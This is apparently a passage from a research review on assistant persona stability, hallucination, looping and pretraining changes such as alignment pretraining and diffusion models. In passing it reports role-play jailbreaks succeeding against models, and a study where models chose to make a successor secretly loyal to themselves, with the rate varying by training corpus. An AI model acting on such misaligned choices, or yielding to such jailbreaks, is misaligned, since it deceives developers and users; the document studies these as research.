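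Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions and again found an early change. The effect was present at the first point they measured, then declined slightly. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, made no meaningful difference. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. The network seems to infer from a page or two of real work that it is in a relaxed conversation with a colleague. The results fit this explanation better than a gradual weakening of its persona.

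These results need some caution because all 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written, so the test partly measures how readily they adopt Claude's manner. The measured effect also depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but in an audit with five judges, some found a change in the opposite direction. The clearest fault is that the same model denies having preferences in one conversation and states them in another; naming a favourite language is not obviously a failure. Answers to direct questions about the model's identity barely changed.

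Models can also settle into recurring patterns when no person is present. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tone, so a small bias grows with every turn.

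Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such end points in more ordinary exchanges. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region distinct from other models' regions. To measure how separate these regions are, they divided the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. This ratio can't fall below 1, because the distance between two groups already includes the spread within each, so finding it above 1 for every model doesn't show that the regions are separate. Better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did debates without assigned sides.

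In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping measured style and content, not how the models described themselves, but their work suggests that an assistant's character depends on who it is talking to as well as on the subject.

### Words and deeds

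An assistant might keep the same name and manner in every conversation and still not act as it says it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models standard psychological questionnaires that measure self-control and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The post-trained versions of six models gave steadier answers than the base versions on five of the six traits, and their traits correlated with one another more as they do in people.

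The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour. In one, the model is told that some of 32 cards carry a penalty and chooses how many to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then is given the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion and may change its answer. People who describe themselves as agreeable tend to conform more, and people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks.

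Only about 24% of the links between a model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, which is close to chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases and was the only model clearly above chance.

Telling a model to be agreeable changed its questionnaire answers much more than its behaviour. With one wording of the instruction, an increase of one standard deviation in the questionnaire score multiplied the odds that the model had received the instruction by about 52. The same increase in the model's tendency to give in to the user multiplied those odds by only 1.03. Other wordings had slightly larger effects on behaviour, but not consistently.

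This is good evidence that a personality questionnaire doesn't predict what a model will do. It is weaker evidence that models misdescribe themselves, because Han and colleagues compared the models with human patterns. An agreeable assistant might reasonably be warm towards users and still keep its answer to a moral dilemma. If no real links existed, about 5% of those tested would normally reach significance by chance, so 24% suggests that some of the scores are related to behaviour, but in different ways than in people. A more direct test would be to ask a model whether it would change its answer under pressure, then apply the pressure.

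Models do better on tests closer to that design. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a stronger model trained on the same information did. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models could describe tendencies they had acquired through fine-tuning, even though no training example had described them. So a network can hold accurate information about its own behaviour, much as it can about which questions it can answer, without using that information when it fills in a questionnaire.

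### Three remedies

The most ambitious remedy is to train models directly for consistency. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* for models that play people, such as a patient for trainee therapists to practise on. These models often fall out of character. For instance, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a single kind remark, perhaps because post-training favours cheerfulness.

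The researchers defined three scores, each using an AI judge to decide whether two pieces of text are consistent. The first is the share of a character's lines that fit its original description. The second compares each line with all earlier ones and counts it as a failure if it contradicts any of them. The third checks whether the conversation still supports the right answers to questions about the character, such as whether a patient dislikes crowds. The researchers then used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, turn by turn, with the whole conversation as context.

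Training cut inconsistency by more than 55% across three roles (a patient, a student and a chat partner). Abdulhai and colleagues checked the scores against human judgements, but the final test used the same kind of AI judge as the training, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge rates as consistent. The characters they trained had detailed descriptions. The same method could work for the Assistant, but only after a developer had written a similarly detailed description of it.

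Lu and colleagues tried to hold the character in place without any further training. Their method, activation capping, adjusts the network's activity h at several layers:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 12, the formula changes nothing, so capping interferes less than a constant push would. Lu and colleagues set τ at roughly the Assistant's normal level and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

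Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a harmful role. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the model, so a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not suffer. For drift that arises naturally, the only evidence is a few replayed conversations. In the one about AI sentience, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion. These examples are promising, but they don't show how often capping would help.

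Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens after the coding session, as any user could. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it one example of a correctly formatted reply. Scores for the assistant's manner rose almost to the maximum in nearly all models. But the reminder includes the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which practically tell the model how to answer a question about its favourite language. On four new tests of formatting, the exchange raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a similar exchange that didn't mention the model's identity. It seems to work as a general reminder to follow instructions, which is still useful for something so short.

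All three remedies mainly change what a model says. Han and colleagues' results suggest that making a model's speech consistent may not make its behaviour consistent. They propose rewarding models for how they act in tasks like the card game, but have not yet tested this.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether post-training selects an existing character or builds a new one by trying to produce the Assistant without post-training. They would steer the activity of a base model such as OLMo-3 along the Assistant Axis and the trait vectors until its answers resembled the finished assistant's as closely as possible, then check for the behaviour that G. and Lindsey found only after post-training. If the steered model became more certain when reading its own text and settled on a subject before it started writing, selection would explain nearly everything. If it sounded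 like the Assistant but did neither, post-training must have added something that selecting an existing character cannot supply.

None of these studies measured naming, manner and behaviour together as a conversation went on, so a different experiment is needed to test how stable the Assistant persona is. Researchers could give copies of one base model different amounts of post-training, then expose each copy to the same long conversations that favour another character. At intervals, they would ask the model who developed it, score its manner, and have it choose how many cards to turn over.

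If the Assistant is a single character competing with others, all three should change at about the same point, and more training should delay that point. If the model's name stays the same while its manner changes, as apparently happened in the coding sessions, the Assistant may be closer to a collection of separately learned habits. A mixture of characters could also produce that result, since it might include a more talkative version of the same Assistant. The card game would help distinguish these two explanations, because a more talkative version of the same character should still take about the same risks.

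## Must pretraining or the architecture change?

Whether more post-training can fix hallucination, looping or an inconsistent persona depends on whether the base model already has what post-training needs. For example, training a model in how to answer won't supply a birthday that was missing from its pretraining data. A developer can correct an assistant's name, manner and behaviour separately with more post-training if they are separate habits, but may have to change the corpus if they come from characters that the network learned in pretraining.

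A change to pretraining or the architecture therefore has to outperform an ordinary base model that has had good post-training, at a similar cost, because almost nobody uses a base model as an assistant without post-training. Most experiments don't compare against a post-trained model in this way.

### Making room for rare facts

Liu and colleagues designed PretrainRL for hallucinations in which a common answer crowds out a rare one. In one case, they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of. The right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They conclude that the model still has some memory of the fact. The ranking is weak evidence for this, since a model with no memory of the fact could produce the same answer by repeating the name in the question.

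The researchers first use beam search to list the answers that a model finds most probable. They remove the right one and treat frequent answers among the rest as falsehoods to suppress. Then they apply direct preference optimization (DPO), treating the right answer as the preferred response, and add ordinary cross-entropy on the true statement:

loss = −ln σ(β [ln r(true) − ln r(false)]) + λ × cross-entropy

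Here r is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β and λ are settings. The cross-entropy term matters because the DPO term can fall without the true answer becoming more probable. With β = 0.1, cutting the false answer's probability to a hundredth of its starting value lowers the DPO term from 0.69 to 0.49 if the true answer's probability stays the same.

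The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects.

| Base model | Before | DPO only | Cross-entropy only | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 13% | 39% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 24% | 16% | 13% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues trained the models on PopQA's own questions, so the gains show that PretrainRL helps a model memorise facts it is given, but not that it improves answers about anything else. The paper's four measures all concern the right answer's rank or probability. They don't test whether a model that is right 38% of the time declines to answer the other 62% of questions when it should.

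The name PretrainRL is also a little misleading, because the researchers started from finished base models, which makes the method a late stage of continued training. On each of two datasets, it added only about two percentage points less to an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B than to the base version. This weakens their argument that post-training is too late because a network's knowledge has become rigid by then. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isn't very informative. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 84% to 0.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 81% after PretrainRL, but so large a drop seems to reflect badly configured fine-tuning more than a limit of post-training.

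### A token for "I don't know"

In 2024, Roi Cohen and colleagues changed the objective more directly. They added an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction was wrong, the loss rewarded moving some probability to the new token, and more if the model was more confident in the mistake. The trained models made fewer factual errors and lost only a little of the knowledge they could express before.

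Cohen's loss ties abstention to the model's own errors, which human examples of "I don't know" in the corpus don't do. It also makes the model match the corpus less closely, because the new abstention token never appears there. A model can fall below the lower bound on hallucination by giving up that match.

The loss that trains the uncertainty token treats a wrong next-token prediction as ignorance, even though the error often has nothing to do with a missing fact. For example, a document may continue "thanks for" with "all" when the model expected "the". Training a model to abstain on questions avoids this problem because it compares whole answers. It also costs far less than a new round of pretraining, so to be worth adding, the token would need to reveal some uncertainty that question-based training misses.

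### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction targets networks that fail to learn a hard first step because the later steps are easy. Developers give the network several output heads. From the same text, one head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on, and the loss is the average of their cross-entropy losses. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used the extra heads only during training. Their finished models still write one token at a time. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied overconfidence after instruction tuning.)

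The first test was Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle, known as the star graph. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, a model given ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data it had. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network suggests why. The extra head has to predict the goal, which appears in the prompt, so the first layer learns to find it there. The second layer can then look up the node that leads to the goal. Ordinary training mixes the learning signals for the two layers, which makes this backward method harder to learn. The proof covers only paths of three nodes, but the same pattern of attention appeared in a standard eight-layer network.

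Multi-token prediction also helps on puzzles without an easy shortcut. In a second puzzle, every node on the path branches, so a model can't simply follow the only link. Ordinary training improved there with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% with seven heads. On Countdown, where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

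More training data can give ordinary next-token training some of the benefit of multi-token prediction. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), one two-token version beat ordinary training on Blocksworld, a classic planning test, by 5.6 percentage points with the smallest training set and by 1.4 with the largest, although a more elaborate version kept a lead of almost 8 points. Changing the training text can also help. *Looking beyond the next token* describes adding a later step of the path to the text as a subgoal, which let models with an ordinary architecture solve longer star graphs.

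Training a network to predict several tokens ahead doesn't give it facts it lacks. DeepSeek-V3, which Huang and colleagues note uses multi-token prediction, gave three false birthdays for Adam Kalai. The method is more promising for reducing loops. Pipis and colleagues produced loops by training a network on a puzzle where it couldn't learn to choose the right path, and predicting further ahead teaches that kind of choice. Whether this carries over to ordinary reasoning is a guess until someone trains a reasoning model with each method and compares how often it loops.

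### Writing the Assistant into the corpus

For persona consistency, the obvious change is to the data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They varied only what the corpus contained about AI. One version had most discussion of AI removed. Two others had about 1% extra synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

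The researchers then gave each model two-choice questions about what it would do as an AI assistant. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned option. When the models were tested after post-training, the prompt also described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

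| Corpus | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The base model's misalignment rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The ordinary model didn't catch up after identical post-training.

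The third row of figures fits poorly with the idea that a model simply takes on the behaviour described in its training text. The model trained on the most text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can suppress a behaviour more easily when the network represents it clearly. But this explanation is incomplete, because models that received such text only near the end of pretraining stayed worse than the ordinary model, at 42–43%.

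Personality tests gave a different result. The base models differed in Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but Tice and colleagues found that post-training removed most of these differences. On the Big Five traits, the base models hardly differed even before post-training. Ordinary post-training therefore mostly determined the models' general character.

A stronger post-training recipe might also have narrowed the gap on the two-choice questions. OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained without the special documents, picked the misaligned option about 8% of the time under the same prompt. It differs from Tice's models in too many ways for a fair comparison, but its result shows that a rate this low doesn't require a special corpus. The safety data in Tice's post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not an AI system's own ambitions.

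*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds short comments in the Assistant's voice to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The researchers wrote a constitution, meaning a list of values, and had another model write the first-person comments based on it. A special token marks the start of each comment. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about half a percent of the training text. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the Assistant spoke in the same voice.

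The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. They compared adding the comments from the start with adding them only in the last stage of pretraining. On moral dilemmas that the training didn't cover, the larger model with early comments chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model, and 19 points less often than the model with late comments. At the smaller scale, these differences were only about 2 and 4 points. Late comments were enough to make a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

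Varying the share of safety data in post-training from zero to 60% hardly changed results on the dilemmas and didn't remove the difference. The researchers also removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of its normal rate, so some of what it learned in pretraining carried over to the finished assistant.

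Yet most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used ordinary conversations instead of ones that matched the character in the corpus. The study also used no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, so its results don't show whether the character would survive modern training.

The two studies' results differ on timing. Tice's team added good documents only to the last billion tokens. Without a system prompt, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15%, compared with 13% when the documents were included throughout. If that holds in larger models, a developer could train a finished base model on such documents instead of starting again. The studies used different documents, tests and model sizes, any of which could explain the difference in results.

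Their main tests also measure values one question at a time. An assistant could choose well in every dilemma and still name the wrong company as its developer or drift out of character during a long conversation. Training documents about a specific assistant could supply its name and nature, but so can a system prompt or a few post-training examples.

### Looking facts up

Retrieval changes the model's input without changing the network. Software searches a collection of documents, or the web, and puts the results into the context before the model answers. This can supply a fact that appears in the corpus once or not at all. None of the changes to training can do this unless somebody adds the fact to the data.

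Alex Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found in 2023 that retrieval helped most with questions about obscure subjects, where models' memory is weakest, but that a misleading passage could spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right. In 2024, Hailey Joren and colleagues found that Google's Gemma answered wrongly about 10% of the time with no retrieved text, and about 66% of the time when the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Like a familiar name, a relevant-looking passage may make the model more likely to answer without giving it the fact it needs.

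Commercial systems had the same difficulty. Also in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that searched real case law and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without search. Those models are old now, so the percentages should not be taken as current, but the cause remains. When a search returns nothing useful, a model that developers have rewarded for guessing will guess. Retrieval therefore reduces how often a model needs to abstain, but post-training still has to teach it to do so.

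### Models that don't write from left to right

A more radical proposal is to replace left-to-right generation with masked diffusion. Developers train a masked diffusion language model by hiding random tokens in a document and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. It could in principle fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning.

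In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) compared two diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size. They asked the models 5,000 factual questions based on Wikipedia, then asked them about 2,000 medicines and species that don't exist. All the error rates are high because these are base models.

| Model | Method | Wrong, share of answers given | Right, share of all questions | Treated invented things as real |
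|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Left to right | 86% | 10% | 73% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 95% | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 89% | 9% | 94% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 93% | 6% | 99% |

The second pair is the better comparison because Dream's developers started from Qwen's parameters. LLaDA's developers trained it separately, so its lower score may reflect its training data rather than how it generates text. However, the conversion from Qwen to Dream changed the parameters and may have erased some facts.

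Diffusion models also make different kinds of mistakes. Sometimes a model places a stray number or programming keyword late in the text, then fills in the words before it to lead up to it, so an answer about a town can turn into a coding tutorial. Current models usually can't change a token once they have placed it, so an error made early in generation stays, much as it does in left-to-right writing.

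The pattern changes after instruction tuning. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model built from the ordinary model Ling-mini-2.0, treated invented medicines and species as real only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for Ling-mini. But on the Wikipedia questions, about 90% of both models' answers were wrong. Guo and Tan found that LLaDA2.0-mini relied on a few stock refusals, one of which made up almost half the total. The two models differ much more in how readily they refuse than in factual knowledge, most likely because of post-training.

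Another source of error comes from filling several blanks at once. Suppose the next two words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that chooses each word independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, even if its probabilities for each position are perfect. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give a lower bound on the resulting mismatch with the data:

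KL divergence ≥ Σ H(yᵢ) − H(y₁ … yₙ)

H is entropy given the text so far. In the example, each word has an entropy of 0.69 and so does the pair, so the divergence is at least 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69. The bound falls to zero when a model fills one blank at a time. Guo and Tan used as many steps as tokens, so this problem probably doesn't explain their results.

Evidence from models that describe images is more mixed. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when Dimple, a diffusion model, wrote in its normal way, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture. When it wrote in a left-to-right style, the rate was 16.2%. The network was the same in both cases, so the way of writing must have caused the difference. But another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate of any model tested, at 11.7%, so diffusion doesn't always make hallucination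 worse.

### Loops under other designs

Diffusion models repeat themselves too. *Latent-DARM* (2026) reports how many sentences repeated a four-word sequence within short plans for solving problems. The rate was 3% for an ordinary Qwen model. For the diffusion model LLaDA, it was 3% with a limit of 64 tokens, 5% with 128 and 11% with 256, so models need to be compared at the same length. Dream, another diffusion model, also scored 3%, but only 62% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 98% for Qwen. Dream apparently repeated itself from one sentence to the next, which the four-word measure does not count.

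More severe cases also occur. *TDGNet* (2026) describes outputs from the instruction-tuned version of Dream that collapse into rows of punctuation, and changing the prompt format didn't fix the problem. When Zhong's team tested diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters, looping outputs filled the entire 32,000-token window, with five to seven times as many tokens generated per step as in normal text.

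One cause of repetition is specific to diffusion models. All the blanks begin as the same token, so before the context has much influence, the network tends to predict the same common words for all of them. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) reports that a few tokens, such as "the", commas and line breaks, made up over 95% of the repeated output in diffusion models that also read images. Using fewer steps made the problem worse.

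Replacing tokens with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, doesn't prevent loops either. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), converting a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to bytes made repetition more common when it reasoned in Chinese. Post-training then reduced faulty outputs, including repetition and stuttering, from 11.9% to 0.2% in one series of models. But accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 98% to 81% after DPO, and extra fine-tuning before DPO raised that only to 93%. Repetition in long texts remained a problem.

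### Why a new architecture can't remove the lower bound

The lower bound on hallucination concerns the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts, so it applies whether the model computes them from left to right, in random order or one byte at a time. The usual training loss for masked diffusion is an upper bound on the cross-entropy of a text, so reducing it also moves the model closer to the corpus distribution. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the corpus concern people who appear once, a diffusion model that closely matches the corpus will invent about as many birthdays as a left-to-right model.

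A new architecture can help with errors that occur because the model fits its training data poorly. Zhong's team found that diffusion models fill the easier squares of a Sudoku first, which they see as an advantage over writing in a fixed order. Better architectures might also improve letter counting, planning or recall of facts in the corpus. If a fact isn't in the corpus, the model needs another source of information or has to abstain.

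### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares changes to pretraining or the architecture with each other and with the best ordinary post-training. Researchers could make this comparison by training networks of the same size on the same corpus, with equal computing budgets. One network would use next-token prediction, another multi-token prediction, a third masked diffusion and a fourth the extra "I don't know" token. A fifth would use next-token prediction, with documents about the Assistant added to the corpus. The shared corpus would also include invented people, some mentioned once and others often.

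Researchers would then post-train each network in two separate versions. The light version would only teach it to follow instructions. The full version would also teach it to abstain, leave loops and keep a stable identity. The ordinary network would get additional post-training to match any extra compute the other designs had used. Researchers would compare wrong answers at the same coverage, loops at the same output length, and how consistently each model kept its name and manner over the same long conversations.

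If the ordinary network matched the other designs after full post-training, developers would have little reason to change pretraining for these failures. If another design still made fewer errors about people in the corpus, it would have learned the facts better or kept a clearer signal of which ones it had learned. Questions about people left out of the corpus would serve as a check, because no design should get their birthdays right more often than chance. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so three runs of each of the five designs would cost roughly half a million dollars before the extra post-training.
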